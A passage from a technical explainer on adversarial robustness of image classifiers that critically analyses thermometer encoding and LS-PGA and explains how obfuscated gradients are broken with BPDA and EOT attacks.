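1. Make a mask for each pixel that leaves only the buckets containing a value within ε.
2. Give every permitted bucket j a random starting score, or logit, uⱼ from a standard normal distribution. Set the logits of all other buckets to −∞.
3. Convert the logits into weights that add up to 1, using a softmax with temperature T:

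$$p_j = \frac{e^{u_j/T}}{\sum_i e^{u_i/T}}$$

4. Blend the codes of the buckets in these proportions. Buckets outside the mask have weight 0 and drop out.
5. Run the network on the blended codes and backpropagate the loss to the logits, which is possible because the softmax and the blending are smooth.
6. Add the gradient, times a step size, to each logit, lower the temperature, and return to step 3.
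7. After the last step, choose the bucket with the highest logit for each pixel (the argmax) and use its exact code.

Suppose the pixel at 0.471 starts with logits of 0.2 for bucket 8 and −0.1 for bucket 9. At T = 1 the weights are 0.574 and 0.426, so bits 1 to 7 of the blend are 1, bit 8 is 0.426 and the rest are 0. If the loss rises with bit 8, the update raises bucket 9's logit and lowers bucket 8's. Once bucket 9 has the higher logit, the final code will have a 1 at bit 8. This code always corresponds to a real image within the budget, because every permitted bucket contains a pixel value the attacker could have used.

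As the temperature T falls, the weights move toward 0 and 1, and the blends come to resemble real codes. In the workshop version, the attack multiplies T by 1.2 at every step, which would raise it. Dividing by 1.2 gives the decay that the text describes. With division, T is still 0.28 after seven steps, and the two starting logits in the example would give weights of 0.746 and 0.254, far from a real code. After the 40 steps of the MNIST experiments, T is below 0.001 and the blend is practically discrete. LS-PGA also differs from PGD in step size. PGD moves every pixel by the same amount because it uses only the sign of the gradient, while the workshop version of LS-PGA uses the gradient itself, so a logit with a small gradient barely moves.

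LS-PGA was stronger than DGA in every case Buckman and colleagues tried, so they used it for all their attacks on encoded images. They also used it for adversarial training. For each batch of training images, they ran LS-PGA against the current network and adjusted the weights so that the network classified the resulting codes correctly. This is the method of Mądry and colleagues with LS-PGA in place of PGD, and in the main experiments the network likewise trained only on adversarial images.

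The trained model was then tested against the same attack. This is risky because adversarial training tends to overfit to the attack used in training, and other attacks may still succeed, as the introduction to the workshop version of *Thermometer Encoding* in effect concedes.

### The reported robustness

For CIFAR-10, Buckman and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a common type of image classifier, with a depth of 30 and a width factor of 4. The rounded and encoded versions had 16 levels each. All attacks took seven steps at ε = 0.031, with PGD for ordinary and rounded pixels and LS-PGA for the two codes. These are the accuracies in the workshop version of *Thermometer Encoding*:

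| Input | Clean, ordinary training | Under attack, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pixels | 94.29% | 1.66% | 87.67% | 41.78% |
| Rounded pixels | 93.49% | 3.57% | 85.75% | 42.09% |
| One-hot code | 93.26% | 53.11% | 88.67% | 67.83% |
| Thermometer code | 94.22% | 50.50% | 89.88% | 79.16% |

The abstract compares the 79.16% with the 50.00% that Mądry and colleagues achieved with a network two and a half times as wide. The thermometer-coded network was 37 points more accurate under attack and 2 points more accurate on clean images than the ordinary network in the same experiment, which was the same size and also adversarially trained. Even without adversarial training, the thermometer-coded network classified about half of the test images correctly under attack. If 79.16% were the true robust accuracy, it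 would still exceed the best result on RobustBench. But adversarial examples made for an ordinary adversarially trained network lowered the accuracy to 67.96%. Athalye and colleagues later used a better attack to reduce it to 30%, and to 0% for the network without adversarial training.

Even without those later attacks, the rounded network's result is a reason to doubt the thermometer network's accuracy under attack. Both networks used the same 16 buckets and so merged the same images, yet after ordinary training the rounded network kept only 3.57% accuracy, while the thermometer network kept 50.50%. Either the thermometer network had learned far safer responses to the levels, although nothing in its training rewarded this, or LS-PGA was a weaker attack than the PGD used on the rounded network.

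The effect of the number of levels is also hard to reconcile with the idea that wide buckets absorb small changes. With adversarial training, the thermometer network's accuracy under attack was 61.88% at 4 levels, 67.23% at 8, 79.16% at 16, 72.91% at 32 and 69.37% at 64. Four levels was the least safe of the five settings, but absorption alone would make it the safest, because far fewer pixel values lie within the attacker's reach of a boundary. The coarser input also lowered clean accuracy, but only by about 5 points, compared with 17 under attack.

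Training on a mix of clean and adversarial images raised clean accuracy to 92.32% and lowered accuracy under attack to 65.67%. With the same mixed training on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, accuracy under attack was 26.85% with the thermometer code and 6.02% without it. On SVHN, where the networks trained only on adversarial images, accuracy under attack at ε = 0.047 was 94.77% with the thermometer code and 59.63% with ordinary pixels. The thermometer network's accuracy under attack was only 3 points below its clean accuracy, even though the attack budget was one and a half times the usual one on CIFAR-10.

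### MNIST and larger budgets

On MNIST, the gain was about one percentage point. With adversarial training at ε = 0.3, accuracy under 40 attack steps was 93.30% for ordinary pixels, 94.23% for rounded pixels, 94.30% for the one-hot code and 94.02% for the thermometer code. Simple rounding thus did about as well as either code. The 94.30% in Buckman and colleagues' abstract is thus the one-hot result in the workshop version's table. Without adversarial training, all four networks had 0% accuracy, so LS-PGA could break an encoded network completely, at least with a large perturbation budget and many steps.

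The workshop version of *Thermometer Encoding* also reports that the settings of LS-PGA mattered little on MNIST. The thermometer network kept 93.74% accuracy with a step size of 1.0 and 93.88% with a step size of 0.001. Buckman and colleagues took this as a sign that their results did not depend on careful tuning. But dividing the step size by a thousand would normally greatly weaken an attack that relied on its steps, so the steps may have added little to the random starting point.

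Buckman and colleagues tested whether the encoding had made their networks less linear by following the predicted class probabilities along a straight line from a clean MNIST image through an adversarial one and beyond. The probabilities of the ordinary network changed mostly in straight segments, while those of the thermometer network were jagged. This supports their claim about linearity but doesn't establish robustness, because a jagged loss can cause gradient masking.

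They also acknowledge that the defense is weak against budgets larger than the one used in training. On MNIST, their encoded networks resisted LS-PGA at every budget up to the training value of 0.3, but accuracy collapsed just above it, while networks with ordinary pixels remained partly accurate. Buckman and colleagues attribute the collapse to the same nonlinearity that helps within the budget. A network can learn to ignore the steps between levels that attacks cross during training, but it isn't trained to ignore the next step. Mądry and colleagues also found a sharp drop shortly after 0.3 in their adversarially trained MNIST network, which used ordinary pixels, so adversarial training probably accounts for some of the effect.

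## Why gradient attacks stall on discretized inputs

PGD changes a pixel only if a tiny change to that pixel would change the loss, as it almost always would with an ordinary network. When the input is rounded or encoded before it reaches the network, a tiny change almost always leaves the pixel in the same bucket, so the network receives exactly the same input and the loss doesn't change.

### A slope of zero

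Rounding to 3 bits maps every value between 0.357 and 0.5 to 3/7, or 0.429, including the pixel stored as 120, or 0.471. The derivative of the rounding function T is the limit of (T(x + h) − T(x))/h as h shrinks to zero. At 0.471, the numerator is zero once h is smaller than 0.029, the distance to the nearest boundary, so the derivative is zero. At the boundary, T jumps by 0.143 however small h is, so the ratio grows without limit on one side and T has no derivative there.

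Backpropagation uses the chain rule, which multiplies the slopes of successive steps:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial T(x_i)} \cdot T'(x_i) = \frac{\partial L}{\partial T(x_i)} \cdot 0 = 0$$

The loss can depend heavily on the rounded value, but the derivative of rounding is zero, so their product in the chain rule is also zero. The same happens with a thermometer code, because each of its K bits is a step function of the pixel value and the chain rule gives a sum of K zeros. For a CIFAR-10 image, the gradient is then 3,072 zeros, unless some value lies exactly on a boundary.

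FGSM adds ε times the sign of the gradient to each value, so a zero gradient leaves the image unchanged. PGD stays at its random starting point, however many steps it takes. In the Carlini-Wagner attack, only the distortion term still has a nonzero gradient, and following it moves the image back toward the original. Run this way, the attacks measure the model's accuracy on clean or slightly noisy images.

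An adversarial example may still be very close to the original image. Suppose the network mislabels an image whenever the rounded value of our pixel is above 0.5. Raising the pixel by 0.031 takes it to 0.502, and its rounded value jumps from 0.429 to 0.571, so the label changes. PGD crosses the boundary only if its random start lands beyond it, which happens about 3% of the time. An attacker who tried the highest permitted value would succeed on the first attempt.

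An attacker can easily try out values for one pixel, but a whole image has too many combinations. With 16 levels and ε = 0.031, the attacker can choose between two buckets for about 2,850 of the 3,072 values in a typical CIFAR-10 image, which gives more than 2^2,800 combinations. The attacker therefore needs some indication of which way to push each value, which the true gradient of a discretized classifier doesn't provide.

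### Masked, obfuscated and shattered gradients

The zero gradient is a case of gradient masking. A network can also come to mask its gradients during training, for instance by learning weights that make them point in the wrong direction. Athalye and colleagues use a narrower term, "obfuscated gradients", for masking that follows necessarily from the way someone designed the defense. They distinguish three kinds:

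- Shattered gradients are nonexistent or incorrect, because the defense contains a non-differentiable operation or is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients come from defenses that make random choices at test time, so a gradient computed for one choice can mislead an attacker about the next.
- Exploding or vanishing gradients come from very long computations, such as feeding a network's output back into it many times, and are too large or too small to use.

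Among nine defenses at the 2018 ICLR conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, they found obfuscated gradients in seven.

Rounding and thermometer encoding both shatter gradients. But Buckman and colleagues attacked encoded images with DGA and LS-PGA, which follow the gradient with respect to the bits of the code, and that gradient is generally not zero. A zero gradient therefore can't explain the 79.16% accuracy under attack that they reported on CIFAR-10. If that figure is too high, LS-PGA must have missed adversarial examples for some other reason.

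### Five warning signs

High accuracy under attack can mean that a network is robust or that the attack is bad at finding adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a bad attack:

1. A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. The iterative attack has the same budget and computes the gradient more often, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck.
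2. A black-box attack, made without the target's weights, succeeds more often than a white-box attack. A white-box attacker could always ignore the weights and run the black-box attack instead.
3. An attack with no limit on distortion succeeds less than 100% of the time. Such an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a truck, which no classifier can resist.
4. Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. Random changes mostly cancel out, so a working gradient attack should find them first.
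5. A much larger budget doesn't make the attack succeed much more often. Every image within the smaller budget is also within the larger one, so true robust accuracy can only fall, and it should fall a lot.

A naive attack on rounded inputs shows several of these signs. With a zero gradient, PGD tries only one random point, so trying 100,000 random points is unlikely to do worse. FGSM returns the original image at every budget, even an unlimited one. The 2-bit network of Panda and colleagues kept about 79% accuracy when the budget doubled from 8 to 16 levels, which is an example of the fifth sign.

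The first sign appears in the CIFAR-10 results of Buckman and colleagues. These are accuracies after ordinary training, under one attack step and under seven:

| Input | One step | Seven steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pixels | 46.15% | 1.66% |
| Rounded pixels | 43.89% | 3.57% |
| One-hot code | 52.07% | 53.11% |
| Thermometer code | 48.50% | 50.50% |

Increasing the attack from one step to seven lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 44 points, but both encoded networks did slightly better under seven steps than under one. Buckman and colleagues label the one-step attack FGSM. FGSM can't change a code, so the one-step attack on the encoded networks was presumably a single step of DGA, which moves every pixel to the bucket with the highest estimated loss. On MNIST, the one-step attack reduced both encoded networks to 0% accuracy, well below the roughly 10% expected from guessing, so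 it must have made good use of the gradient. If it was DGA, the CIFAR-10 figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that LS-PGA was stronger than DGA in every case.

With adversarial training, this sign of stalling disappears. The thermometer network's accuracy was 80.96% after one attack step and 79.16% after seven. But that drop is small compared with the ordinary network's, from 59.7% to 41.78%.

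### Transferred examples beat the white-box attack

A white-box attacker is free to use examples made on another network, so accuracy under a transfer attack is also an upper bound on white-box robust accuracy. Buckman and colleagues tested their networks on examples made with an adversarially trained network that took ordinary pixels. Every network in this table had adversarial training too, on a mix of clean and adversarial images in the case of CIFAR-100:

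| Images | Input | White-box attack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary pixels | 41.78% | 67.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rounded pixels | 42.09% | 72.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | One-hot code | 67.83% | 61.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | Thermometer code | 79.16% | 67.96% |
| SVHN | Ordinary pixels | 59.63% | 46.77% |
| SVHN | One-hot code | 87.34% | 43.40% |
| SVHN | Thermometer code | 94.77% | 48.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary pixels | 6.02% | 11.77% |
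| CIFAR-100 | One-hot code | 23.35% | 42.46% |
| CIFAR-100 | Thermometer code | 26.85% | 41.97% |

On CIFAR-10, the white-box attack did more damage than the transfer attack to the ordinary and rounded networks, as a white-box attack should. But the transfer attack did more damage to both encoded networks, and Athalye and colleagues cite the thermometer result as evidence of shattered gradients. Examples made on an adversarially trained one-hot network reduced the thermometer network's accuracy slightly further, to 67.43%. The original paper's results therefore imply that the network's robust accuracy was at most 67.43%, almost 12 points below the published figure.

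The gap on SVHN was 46 points. Even examples made on an ordinary network without adversarial training, which usually transfer poorly to an adversarially trained one, reduced the thermometer network's accuracy to 84.97%, almost 10 points below its white-box result. But SVHN complicates the argument, because the network with ordinary pixels, which has no discretization to shatter its gradients, also did worse under transfer than under white-box attack. Perhaps ten PGD steps were too few, or that network had learned to mask its gradients.

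Comparing the networks under the same transferred examples avoids this problem. On SVHN, the thermometer code raised accuracy by 35 points under the white-box attacks and by 2 points under transfer. On CIFAR-10, the gains were 37 points and 1 point. Examples made on a network with ordinary pixels should transfer best to another such network, so if anything this comparison favors the thermometer code.

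On CIFAR-100, transferred examples did not lower accuracy more than the white-box attack did, so this sign of a weak white-box attack is missing. Mixed training can't be the whole explanation, because a thermometer network with mixed training on CIFAR-10 still scored 65.67% under the white-box attack and 61.39% under transfer. The missing sign is weak evidence that the white-box attack on CIFAR-100 was good, since the transferred examples may just have been less effective.

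Transfer also helps with a puzzle about the number of levels. Wide buckets should absorb more small changes, yet under LS-PGA the coarsest thermometer network was the least robust. The transferred examples give the opposite order:

| Levels | White-box attack (LS-PGA) | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.88% | 72.96% |
| 8 | 67.23% | 71.11% |
| 16 | 79.16% | 67.96% |
| 32 | 72.91% | 59.32% |
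| 64 | 69.37% | 51.82% |

Accuracy under transfer attacks falls steadily as the buckets get narrower. Buckman and colleagues write that networks with fewer levels were more robust, probably because larger buckets absorb more perturbations. This fits their transfer results well but not their white-box results for the thermometer code. LS-PGA was the stronger of the two attacks with 4 or 8 levels and the weaker with 16 or more. The 79.16% in the abstract comes from the setting where LS-PGA did the least damage.

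The thermometer network may still have had some robustness despite these results. Bender, Li and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Defense Through Diverse Directions* that high white-box accuracy is a strong sign of obfuscated gradients when black-box accuracy is low, and a sign of both obfuscation and real improvement when black-box accuracy is fair. The CIFAR-10 network, with 68% accuracy under transfer, looks like the second case. The real improvement probably came from adversarial training, since the later attack by Athalye and colleagues left 30% accuracy when the network was adversarially trained and none when it wasn't.

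### The same information, 47 points apart

The rounded and thermometer networks received the same information, because both sorted pixel values into the same 16 buckets. The 47-point gap between their scores after ordinary training, 3.57% and 50.50%, should therefore mean that the thermometer network learned to resist adversarial examples better or that the attack was weaker against it. The transfer results suggest that it was only slightly more resistant. On the same examples from an adversarially trained network, the thermometer network scored 57.04% and the rounded one 51.74%, a gap of 5 points. On examples from an ordinarily trained network, the gap was about 10 points. When the two networks were themselves adversarially trained, the rounded one did better, by 72.52% to 67.96%. The transferred examples weren't made for either network, so they are only a rough test, but most of the 47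 points seem to come from the weaker attack.

When Buckman and colleagues attacked the rounded network with PGD, its accuracy fell from 93.49% on clean images to 3.57%. If PGD had used the true derivative of rounding, accuracy would have stayed close to 93.49%. PGD must therefore have had a usable gradient, but they don't explain where it came from.

The PGD attack on the rounded network may have computed the gradient as if the rounding were absent. That would be a simple form of BPDA, the method Athalye and colleagues later used to break thermometer encoding, so the rounded network would already have faced the better attack. Alternatively, PGD may have altered the images after the rounding. The network would then have received values that rounding never produces, and the attacker would have had more options than with LS-PGA. In that case, 3.57% would understate the rounded network's robustness,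 and the comparison would be weaker evidence.

### How strong was LS-PGA?

Buckman and colleagues claim a gain on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known white-box attack. But they compare PGD on ordinary pixels with LS-PGA on thermometer codes, so the gain is real only if LS-PGA attacks codes about as well as PGD attacks pixels. The settings in the workshop version give reason to doubt that it does.

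LS-PGA gives each permitted bucket a random starting logit, adjusts the logits along the gradient, then picks the bucket with the highest logit. The stated step size is 0.01, and the CIFAR-10 attack took seven steps. If the attack used only the sign of the gradient, each step would move a logit by 0.01, so no logit would move by more than 0.07 in total. The starting logits typically differ by far more than that because they are drawn from a standard normal distribution.

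At 16 levels, a pixel has at most two buckets to choose from. Let D be the amount by which the less harmful bucket leads at the start. D has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √2. Seven steps can raise one logit by 0.07 and lower the other by 0.07, so they overturn a lead of at most 0.14. With Φ as the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the share of pixels that switch is

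$$P(0 < D < 0.14) = \Phi\left(\frac{0.14}{\sqrt{2}}\right) - \frac{1}{2} \approx 0.04$$

Only about 4% of these pixels would leave their randomly assigned starting bucket, so about 54% would end up in the more harmful bucket, compared with 50% by chance. On a linear unit with equal weights, this would have about 8% of the effect of choosing the more harmful bucket every time. Correcting half of the wrong starting choices would take 48 steps. PGD does not have this problem, because seven steps of 2 levels can move a pixel across 14 of the 16 levels in its permitted range.

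The printed formulas, taken literally, would make the attack even weaker. LS-PGA adds the raw gradient, so its steps are even smaller wherever the gradient is below 1. The rising temperature would reach 3.6 after seven steps and mix the two buckets almost equally. The pseudo-code computes each new blend from the previous blend instead of the updated logits, so the gradient would never affect the image. This error is probably a slip in the write-up, because the formulas in the text don't contain it.

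All this is inferred from the printed settings, and some evidence suggests that the code behind the results differed from them. On MNIST, Buckman and colleagues found that a step size of 0.001 did about as much damage as one of 1.0. On the same assumption, 40 steps of the smaller size could move a logit by at most 0.04, so the attack should have been little better than random noise. An adversarially trained network ought to cope well with noise, yet accuracy was 5 points lower than on clean images. Either random changes of up to 0.3 per pixel do more harm than expected, or the logits moved further than the printed settings allow.

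The examples that LS-PGA produced on CIFAR-10 also seem to have been more than noise. Those made on the ordinarily trained thermometer network lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained network with ordinary pixel inputs from 87.67% to 73.78%, while PGD examples made on an ordinarily trained network lowered it only to 85.60%. Unless converting the codes back into pixels enlarged the changes, LS-PGA must have followed the gradient to some extent, so the 4% is probably too low an estimate of what the attack did in practice. Athalye and colleagues published their reimplementation of the defense, where the step size could be checked.

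As evidence that LS-PGA had converged, Buckman and colleagues plotted the loss and gradient size at each step for one MNIST image. By step 40 the loss had leveled off and the gradient had vanished. But the temperature schedule alone could make the gradient vanish. If the temperature falls, nearly all the weight goes to one bucket, and small changes to the logits no longer matter. If it rises, the softmax divides the logits by an ever larger number, so small changes to them again have little effect. Either way, the attack would stop even if it had not found the worst image. The CIFAR-10 attack ran for only seven steps, well short of 40.

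LS-PGA has another weakness, which doesn't depend on the step size. It computes its gradients at blended codes, in which some bits are fractions. No real image produces such a code, so a gradient computed there may be a poor guide to the loss on real codes. LS-PGA uses these blended codes in both the forward and backward passes. Athalye and colleagues found a similar problem with their own attack on thermometer encoding, which was many times less effective when they used a smooth approximation of the encoding in both passes instead of only the backward pass.

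The best evidence that LS-PGA is weak is that a better attack did much more damage to the same kind of network. Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the reported accuracy of about 80% under LS-PGA, then reduced it to 30% with their own attack. In the slides for their conference talk, Athalye and Carlini (2018) say that they reproduced the original claims and showed their results to the defenses' authors, which makes it unlikely that they had only broken a faulty copy.

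## Attacking through the discretization with an approximate gradient

Rounding and thermometer encoding give PGD a zero gradient, but the network behind them still has a useful one. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses that gradient. The attacker runs the real defense in the forward pass, then replaces the derivative of the discretization with that of a smooth approximation in the backward pass.

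### Treating the derivative as 1

The simplest case is a defense that puts a preprocessing step g in front of a finished classifier f, so that the prediction is f(g(x)). If g changed images a lot, the classifier would fail on clean ones, so usually g(x) ≈ x. A function that stays close to x must rise about as fast as x overall, even if it does so in jumps. BPDA therefore sets the derivative of g to 1. The chain rule then leaves only the gradient of f, evaluated at the preprocessed image:

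$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker rounds the image, backpropagates the loss to the rounded image, and uses the resulting gradient to change the unrounded image.

For rounding, a slope of 1 is correct on average. At 3 bits, neighboring levels are 1/7 apart. If a pixel lies at a random position in its bucket, raising it by a small amount h takes it across a boundary with probability 7h. Each crossing raises the output by 1/7, so the average rise is h, the same as without rounding.

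This method comes from neural network training. In *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013), Bengio, Léonard and Courville wanted to train networks with units that output only 0 or 1, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. One of their solutions was to backpropagate through such a unit as if it were the identity function. They credit the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton and call it the straight-through estimator. They tried it on MNIST in a network where binary units switched 2,000 other units on and off. To their surprise, it had the lowest test error of the seven variants they compared, 1.39%.

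The estimator is biased, meaning that it differs from the true gradient even on average. It has the right sign for a single layer of binary units, but not necessarily when the gradient passes through more layers. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it can still work if the gradient has the wrong size, but not if it has the wrong sign for most pixels.

### One pixel at 3 bits

A pixel with the value 0.20 becomes 1.4 when multiplied by 7, which rounds to 1, so the network receives 1/7, or 0.143. The next rounding boundary is at 1.5/7 = 0.214. With a budget of 0.031, the attacker can raise the pixel to 0.231, past that boundary.

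Suppose the loss rises at a rate of 3 per unit of the rounded value. The true gradient with respect to the pixel is 3 × 0 = 0, so ordinary PGD doesn't move it. BPDA computes 3 × 1 = 3, which is positive, and raises the pixel by the step size, here 0.01:

| Step | Pixel | Pixel × 7 | Network receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 1.40 | 1/7 = 0.143 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 1.47 | 1/7 = 0.143 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 1.54 | 2/7 = 0.286 |

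The first step doesn't change the network's input. If no other pixel has crossed a boundary either, the gradient stays the same, so the second step also raises the pixel's value and takes it across the boundary. The network's input then jumps by 0.143, and the loss rises by about 0.43 if it is roughly linear over that distance. Assuming a slope of 1 gives a predicted rise of 0.03 for each step, which is wrong both times, but it gives the right direction to move the pixel.

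The attack works because the attacker keeps the unrounded image between steps. The network receives the same input whether the pixel is 0.20 or 0.21, but in the attacker's copy the pixel is now closer to the boundary, so small steps in the same direction add up until one of them crosses it. If the gradient turned negative at 2/7, the next step would take the pixel back to 0.21, and the pixel would keep switching between the two buckets. A careful attacker therefore keeps the best image found so far rather than relying on the last one.

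BPDA moves some pixels without changing the network's input. For example, it will move a pixel at 0.15 to 0.119 or 0.181, the limits of the allowed perturbation, but both values are in the same bucket as 0.15.

### The general attack

Not every defense returns something close to its input. A thermometer code, for instance, is a list of bits and not a pixel value. The general form of BPDA allows any differentiable stand-in h for the real operation g. Combined with PGD, it looks like this:

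```
given: image x, label y, budget ε, step size α, number of steps N,
       real defense g, stand-in h, network f, loss L

x' ← x plus a random change of at most ε per value, clipped to [0, 1]
repeat N times:
    z  ← g(x')                                   (forward: real defense)
    u  ← gradient of L(f(z), y) with respect to z
    d  ← u times the derivative of h at x'       (backward: stand-in)
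    x' ← x' + α · sign(d)
    x' ← x' clipped to within ε of x, and to [0, 1]
    if f(g(x')) gives a label other than y: return x'
return x'
```

With h(x) = x, the derivative is 1 and d equals u, which is the straight-through case. The method also works for a non-differentiable operation in the middle of a network. The attacker backpropagates normally down to that operation, uses the stand-in's derivative there, and continues to the image. The attacker can also use the gradient in the Carlini-Wagner attack instead of PGD, as Athalye and colleagues did against defenses claimed to be robust in ℓ2. They warn that BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients, because each step is only approximately correct.

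People who train networks with binary or spiking units use the same method and often call it a surrogate gradient. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) notes that "straight-through" has two meanings in that literature. Some authors use it for an estimator derived from a probability model of binary units, and others for replacing the derivative with 1, which is a surrogate gradient that substitutes the identity function. BPDA uses the second, cruder method.

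### Why the forward pass must stay real

Using the stand-in for the defense in both passes and running ordinary PGD would be simpler, but it would attack a different classifier. If the defense is rounding and the stand-in is the identity, that classifier is just the undefended network, and the attack becomes a static one, which rounding often undoes. The attacker would stop once the undefended network mislabeled the image, even if the network still labeled the rounded image correctly.

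When the forward pass uses the real discretization, every gradient comes from an image that the defended network could actually receive, and the attack continues until that network misclassifies the image. The attack on thermometer encoding was much weaker when it used the approximation in both passes. Athalye and colleagues report that doing so failed completely against PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to move an image toward a more probable one.

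### A stand-in for the thermometer code

Bit k of a thermometer code with l levels switches on when the pixel value x passes k/l. Athalye and colleagues replace this step with a ramp that starts at the same place:

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min\left(\max\left(x - \frac{k}{l},\, 0\right),\, 1\right)$$

They write that rounding the ramp down (the floor) gives the real code, but only rounding up (the ceiling) does. For x = 0.66 and ten levels, the ramps have the values 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Rounding them up gives the right code, 1111110000, while rounding them down gives ten zeros. Rounding down gives only zeros for any pixel, because x − k/l is always less than 1 when k is at least 1. The error doesn't affect the attack, because the forward pass uses the real code and the backward pass needs only the slope of the ramp.

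That slope is 1 where x is above k/l and 0 where it is below. The chain rule adds up the contributions of all the bits:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{l} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tau_k} \cdot \frac{d\hat{\tau}_k}{dx} = \sum_{k\,:\,k/l < x} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tau_k}$$

The pixel's gradient is therefore the sum of the gradients of the bits that are already on. In the earlier example with 16 levels, a pixel at 0.471 had bits 1 to 7 switched on, and the only change the attacker could make was to switch on bit 8. The sum leaves out the gradient at bit 8, which estimates the effect of that change.

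The sum can still give the right direction if the network responds to brightness fairly regularly. If a first-layer unit has similar weights for all the levels, its response rises or falls steadily as the pixel gets brighter. The gradients of bits 1 to 7 then have the same sign as the gradient of bit 8, and so does their sum. A network can learn an irregular response, but ordinary training does little to encourage one because neighboring brightness levels in photographs mostly have similar meanings.

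The attack can succeed even when the approximate gradient gives the wrong direction for some pixels. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.031 in the direction that raises a linear unit's output increases that output by about 95m, where m is the average size of the unit's weights. If the weights are of similar size and only 60% of the changes go the right way, the output still rises by (0.6 − 0.4) × 95m = 19m. This is about eleven times the 1.7m that random changes of the same size typically produce.

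Later steps can correct some of the mistakes. When the pixel at 0.471 crosses 0.5, bit 8 switches on and its gradient enters the sum. If switching it on was a serious mistake, the sum may turn negative and push the pixel back.

This stand-in gives a zero gradient for any pixel below 1/16, because such a pixel has no bits switched on and its sum is empty. Gradient steps can change the pixel only if the random start moves it past the first boundary. This affects few pixels in a typical photograph, but it would affect most of an MNIST image, which is largely black. Athalye and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, not MNIST, because they attacked each defense only on the harder of its datasets.

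### What remained of thermometer encoding

Athalye and colleagues first attacked a thermometer-encoded network with ordinary training. LS-PGA left it with 50% accuracy at ε = 0.031, in line with the original result. BPDA reduced its accuracy to 1% at ε = 0.015, half the usual budget, and to 0% at 0.031. They found that the encoding gave no measurable improvement over a standard network.

The adversarially trained version's accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, compared with 67% under transferred examples. Adversarial training on ordinary pixels kept 47 to 50%, so adding the encoding to adversarial training made the defense weaker.

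Some of the difference between the attacks may come from the number of steps. The published CIFAR-10 attack with LS-PGA took seven steps, while Athalye and colleagues ran their attacks until they converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps. The results therefore don't isolate the benefit of the better gradient. The original figures still overstate the defense's robustness, because a white-box attacker can take as many steps as they like.

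The encoding probably harmed adversarial training because training can only lower the loss on the examples that the training attack finds. On the thermometer network, LS-PGA failed on about 70% of the test images for which BPDA found an adversarial example. If it missed a similar share during training, the network rarely trained on its worst inputs, so training did little to lower the loss on them. Training on FGSM examples had failed for much the same reason.

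Training with LS-PGA raised accuracy under BPDA from 0% to 30%. This result does not prove that thermometer codes are inherently less robust than ordinary pixels, because the encoding and the training attack changed together, and Athalye and colleagues do not report retraining the network on BPDA examples. They did establish that the encoding made the standard training attack unusable and that its replacement, LS-PGA, was not good enough.

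### Five input transformations on ImageNet

*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, by Guo and colleagues, appeared at the same 2018 conference and tested bit-depth reduction on much larger images. It was one of five transformations:

- Cropping and rescaling takes random crops of the image and enlarges them.
- Bit-depth reduction rounds the pixel values.
- JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice.
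- Total variance minimization drops random pixels and fills the gaps with a smooth reconstruction.
- Image quilting rebuilds the image out of small patches from clean images, and cuts the overlaps between patches so that the seams don't show.

Guo and colleagues treated cropping, rounding and JPEG as baselines and proposed the other two as new defenses. They combined the transformations with several ImageNet classifiers, including adversarially trained ones. According to Athalye and colleagues, the strongest defenses kept more than 60% accuracy with a ResNet-50 classifier under the strongest attack Guo and colleagues tried. Guo and colleagues' white-box attacks did not succeed, and they thought it particularly important that the attacker could not know the test-time random choices.

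Athalye and colleagues reproduced these results on Inception v3 and then matched an attack to each transformation. For rounding and JPEG, they used BPDA with the identity as the stand-in. For cropping they used expectation over transformation (EOT), which handles random defenses by averaging the gradient over many random draws:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[f(t(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right]$$

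The attacker doesn't need to know which crop the defense will choose, because they look for a perturbation that works on most crops. Total variance minimization and quilting are random and non-differentiable, so attacking them required both EOT and BPDA.

Against the strongest of the five defenses, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% and made the model output the randomly chosen target label every time.

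The size of the budget is unclear because the text gives a root-mean-square change of 0.05, or about 13 of the 256 pixel levels, while the summary table gives 0.005. The text also describes it as the smallest budget in the original paper, where it appears as a "normalized" distance of 0.01. If that means 1% of the image's own ℓ2 length, the root-mean-square change is about 0.005 for an image of medium brightness, so the table is probably right.

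The 0% is for the strongest defense, and Athalye and colleagues don't give a separate figure for rounding. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020) do in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*. They attacked 100 ImageNet images through several kinds of preprocessing, limiting the root-mean-square perturbation to 0.05. After 50 rounds of BPDA, accuracy with bit-depth reduction was below 5%, and the attack produced its target label on more than 90% of the images. JPEG and total variance minimization did no better.

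### Preprocessing that is far from the identity

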